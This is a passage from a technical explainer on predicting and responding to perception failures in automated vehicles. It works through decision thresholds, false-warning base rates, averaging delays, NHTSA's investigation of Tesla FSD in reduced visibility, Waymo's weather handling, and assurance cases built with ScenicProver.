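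slow down: 5 + 50*p*

pull over: 40

Carrying on is the best choice when the probability of failure is below 10%, slowing down is best between 10% and 70%, and pulling over is best above 70%. If a failure were ten times as bad, for instance outside a school, the car should slow down from 1% and pull over from 7%.

These thresholds only work if the predicted probabilities are about right. In the earlier example of a predictor built on computed fog, the perception model failed on 20% of the frames with a predicted failure rate of 5%. A car using that predictor would carry on when it should slow down.

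Each response also needs time and has its own weakness. The times below are for a car travelling at 80 km/h that brakes gently, at 2 m/s²:

| Response | Time needed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on another sensor | almost none | the same conditions may impair both sensors |
| Slow to 50 km/h | 4 s | the detector may still miss objects at the shorter stopping distance |
| Double the gap from 1.5 to 3 s | 12 s, if 10 km/h slower than the car ahead | no help if the detector has lost the car ahead |
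| Hand over to the driver | about 10 s | the driver may be distracted and has to look through the same fog |
| Stop | 11 s and 123 m | the car must find a safe place with impaired sensors |
| Refuse to start | none on the road | forecasts can miss patches of fog |

The ten-second handover time comes from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision. After asking the driver to take over, such a car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself.

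An action that takes longer needs an earlier warning. For example, a car might drive into a fog bank where visibility falls by one metre for every metre of road, using a detector that is no longer good enough when visibility is below 150 metres. Slowing to 50 km/h takes 75 metres of road, so the car has to start slowing when visibility is still 225 metres. During a ten-second handover at 80 km/h, the car covers 222 metres, so it has to alert the driver when visibility is 372 metres. Visibility will often drop below 372 metres without reaching 150, and each time the driver gets an unnecessary alert.

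A predictor that detects failure only in the current frame therefore suits quick responses, such as switching to radar. Handing over control or stopping requires a prediction several seconds ahead, which can be based on a falling visibility reading, a report from a vehicle further along the road, or a weather map.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose failure conditions fill 2% of operating minutes. A predictor warns in 90% of those minutes (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of the others (its specificity). In 1,000 minutes, the counts are:

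| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Detector failing (20 minutes) | 18 | 2 |
| Detector working (980 minutes) | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 warnings (27%) are correct, and the predictor misses a tenth of the failure minutes. False warnings outnumber correct ones because there are 49 times as many minutes without a failure as with one.

The predictor is still informative. A warning raises the probability of failure from 2% to 27%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 0.2%. With the costs above, 27% is high enough to justify slowing down but far too low to justify pulling over. The 67 warnings come to about four an hour, three of them false, and a driver who had to respond to them all might soon stop taking them seriously.

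Raising sensitivity to 99% would hardly help, since only 29% of warnings would then be right. Raising specificity to 99% would make 65% of them right. The share of correct warnings also depends on where the vehicle drives. The original predictor would be right in 82% of its warnings in a foggy valley where failure conditions are present in 20% of the minutes, but in fewer than 4% in a dry region where they are present in 0.2%. A manufacturer that tests the predictor on equal numbers of failures and successes would find that 95% of its warnings are right, and could badly misjudge how reliable they will be for drivers.

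### What averaging adds and what it delays

Combining several readings removes some false warnings. Suppose the predictor gives one reading per second with the same error rates, and the car acts only if at least two of the last three readings are warnings. If the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.7% and the miss rate from 10% to 2.8%. About 73% of the warnings the car acts on are then correct.

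But errors in successive readings are rarely independent, because a pale wall that looks like fog in one second will usually look like fog in the next. If half the false alarms and half the misses have causes that last through all three readings, only about 42% of warnings are right. The LiDAR monitor TRIM, for example, gained little from using four frames instead of one.

Averaging also delays the warning. If a failure begins suddenly, the two-out-of-three rule takes at least one second longer to detect it than a single reading, and a car at 80 km/h travels 22 metres in that time. When visibility falls steadily, a ten-second average lags by about five seconds. In the fog bank, the average would still be 372 metres when the true visibility had dropped to 261. To leave ten seconds for the handover, the car would have to alert the driver when the average fell to 483 metres.

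A designer can use averages over short periods for minor, reversible actions and over longer periods for actions such as ending the journey. Separate thresholds for starting and ending a response also help. A car might slow down when the predicted failure probability exceeds 10% and speed up again only after it has stayed below 5% for half a minute. Without such a rule, the car can keep slowing down and speeding up, as in the Milton Keynes study.

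### The Tesla investigation

The largest public case about visibility warnings concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It perceives the road using only cameras. In October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating how FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone, according to the Daily Journal's *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*.

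By March 2026, the count had grown to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. On 18 March, NHTSA closed the preliminary stage with a summary of its findings and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, with a second document. Both documents are titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million.

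The alleged defect is in what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when it began to phase out radar. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

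The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars.

Three out of nine is a weak result for the update, and "affected" doesn't necessarily mean "prevented". The figure also isn't an estimate of the system's sensitivity, because the nine cases exclude drivers who got a timely warning and avoided a crash. Nine cases are also too few for a precise estimate. The crashes also don't show how often the system gives unnecessary warnings. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.

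### What the regulator wants to measure

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for most of the figures an engineer would need to judge a run-time predictor. It asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the visibility or fog density where Tesla knows it. Those distances would be points on a performance map.

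The request also divides the warning into three intervals: from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages. Suppose the system takes two seconds to recognise glare and another half second to alert the driver, who then needs three seconds to look up and brake. At 100 km/h, the car travels 153 metres before braking begins. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes another 48 metres, so a stationary car would have to be at least 201 metres ahead when the glare starts for the driver to stop in time. An attentive driver could save dozens of metres by reacting sooner, while shortening the computation by a tenth of a second would save less than three metres.

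NHTSA asks for the classification threshold and the counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the warning software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks how many training, validation and test examples contained fog, glare or dust. It asks about changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

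In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers. A quieter alert makes false warnings less annoying, so a designer can tolerate more of them. But a driver who is looking away may not notice a silent yellow message, which lengthens the slowest part of the response.

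NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers fewer conditions than a performance map would. It covers conditions that the vehicle can't clear, and according to a footnote, wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. But Mahin and colleagues found that detectors can do much worse at night, so a system could give every warning the definition calls for and still give no warning when its detector is failing in the dark.

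### Tesla's position and the current status

When the investigation began, the Daily Journal reported that Tesla had repeatedly said FSD can't drive the car itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of camera performance from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

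Some of Tesla's publicity seems to contradict the need for warnings. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA quotes this and 14 other public statements and asks whether each one matches what the system can do. A driver who expects FSD to cope with fog has less reason to watch the road before an alert or to act on one.

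The public documents do not show whether Tesla used simulation to build its warning system. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first answers secret indefinitely, arguing that they explain how FSD works in reduced visibility and would help competitors. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). NHTSA has asked Tesla for any simulations, tests and studies related to the defect, but the request does not establish that any simulations exist.

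Tesla's answers to 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA gave it six more weeks to answer eight of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Those eight include the requests for the details of each crash and for the list of driver alerts with their thresholds. Answers on detection distances, warning intervals and false-positive counts were still due on the original date.

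*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026), about a crash on 13 October 2026, still described EA26002 as an engineering analysis. Transport Topics noted in March that this stage could provide the basis for a recall.

Tesla's release notes for FSD version 15, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (November 2026), list improved speed handling in bad weather. Choosing a suitable speed automatically is a sensible response because it doesn't depend on the driver. According to the same notes, driver monitoring is less strict in the faster driving profiles, which could make a handover slower. Tesla also claims 25 times better handling of safety-critical cases, but the notes don't break this figure down by weather.

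### Operating without a driver

Waymo's driverless taxis have no one at the wheel to take over. The company's safety report describes cars that detect a sudden change, such as a snowstorm, and come to a safe stop until conditions improve. The industry calls this stopped state a minimal risk condition. A remote operator can also keep cars off the road before the weather arrives, so dozens of them don't have to look for a place to stop in the same storm.

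In 2022, Waymo described how it uses its cars' sensors as mobile weather stations. The system calculates a measure of visibility from the sensor data and combines reports from many cars into a local weather map, which can show, for example, coastal fog moving into San Francisco. A car approaching a fog bank can get a warning from one already inside it, which gives it more time for a slow response. Waymo's description doesn't include the visibility at which it stops its service, so outsiders can't compare that limit with the cars' detection performance.

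### What an assurance case needs

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument relies on a predictor built from simulated conditions, the evidence has to cover the simulator as well.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use simulation but requires them to show that it is credible. The assessment covers what the simulation can represent, how closely its results match reality, whether the software works correctly, whether its users are competent to run it, and whether it suits its purpose. For a fog warning, a manufacturer could supply results from paired tests in real fog at several measured visibilities.

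UN Regulation No. 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to have strategies for conditions that shorten its detection range. These can include preventing the driver from switching the system on, handing control back to the driver, and reducing speed. The manufacturer must describe these strategies for assessment before approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually examines a system like Tesla's only after crashes or complaints.

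Under ISO 21448, the case also has to connect the predictor to the triggering conditions identified during design. For each condition, engineers can record whether the predictor detects it, how long that takes, and what the vehicle does next. For low sun on a wet road, they might record a sensitivity of 90% and a delay of one second. For mud on the lens, they might have no test results, so they can't rely on a warning and need another safeguard, such as a camera-cleaning check before departure. They add new triggering conditions found in operation to the same record.

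Finally, the case needs a rule for redoing the performance map when the detector changes. One practical rule is to run the old and new detectors on the same objects near the performance boundary and redo the map in that region if recall falls by more than chance would explain. Suppose that, out of 500 objects, the new detector misses 30 that the old one found and finds 10 that the old one missed. Recall has fallen by 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.013, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance, so the engineers should redo the map there. This check is needed even if average performance improves, because retraining can improve performance in clear weather and reduce it in snow.

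The vehicle's records must also show which detector, map and threshold it was using. NHTSA was unsure which Teslas had the updated warning system, which shows how hard it is to judge a change without such records.

### Combining the evidence in a proof

ScenicProver, a framework that Eric Vin and colleagues published in 2025, helps engineers connect such evidence to a claim about the whole vehicle. It builds on Scenic, the language that Torfah and colleagues used to describe their taxiing scenes. The engineer divides the system into components and gives each a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. For example, a radar's contract might assume rain below 20 mm/h and guarantee a distance error of less than half a metre.

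Simulated tests, a formal proof, or an outside source such as the sensor's manufacturer can support a contract. ScenicProver combines the contracts and generates an assurance case that records where each guarantee came from. The case study is an emergency braking system that combines several sensors. Manufacturers' guarantees cover the radar and laser sensors in their rated conditions, so the researchers could focus their tests on the conditions where the outcome was uncertain. With the same amount of computation, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the system as a whole.

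A simplified calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose 95% of journeys take place in rated conditions, where the guarantees imply a failure probability of at most 0.01%. An engineer runs 3,000 tests in the other 5% and finds no failures, so the failure probability there is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The overall limit is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000145,

or about 0.015%. If the engineer had spread 3,000 tests without a failure over all conditions and ignored the guarantees, the limit would have been 0.1%, nearly seven times as high.

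The stronger result depends on the manufacturers' guarantees and on the share of journeys in rated conditions. If heavy rain is more common than assumed, the 95% is wrong. If the car can't detect that the rain has exceeded 20 mm/h, it may keep relying on a radar whose guarantee no longer applies.

A run-time predictor can have a contract of its own. In the base-rate example, failure conditions fill 2% of the minutes and the predictor recognises 90% of them. If the fallback works in 95% of those cases, the share of minutes in which a failure goes unhandled is

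0.02 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.0029,

or 0.29% instead of 2%. If sensitivity drops to 60% in real fog, the share rises to 0.86%. A proof that uses the sensitivity measured in simulation would still arrive at 0.29%, so the contract has to state the conditions in which engineers have checked that figure against real images.
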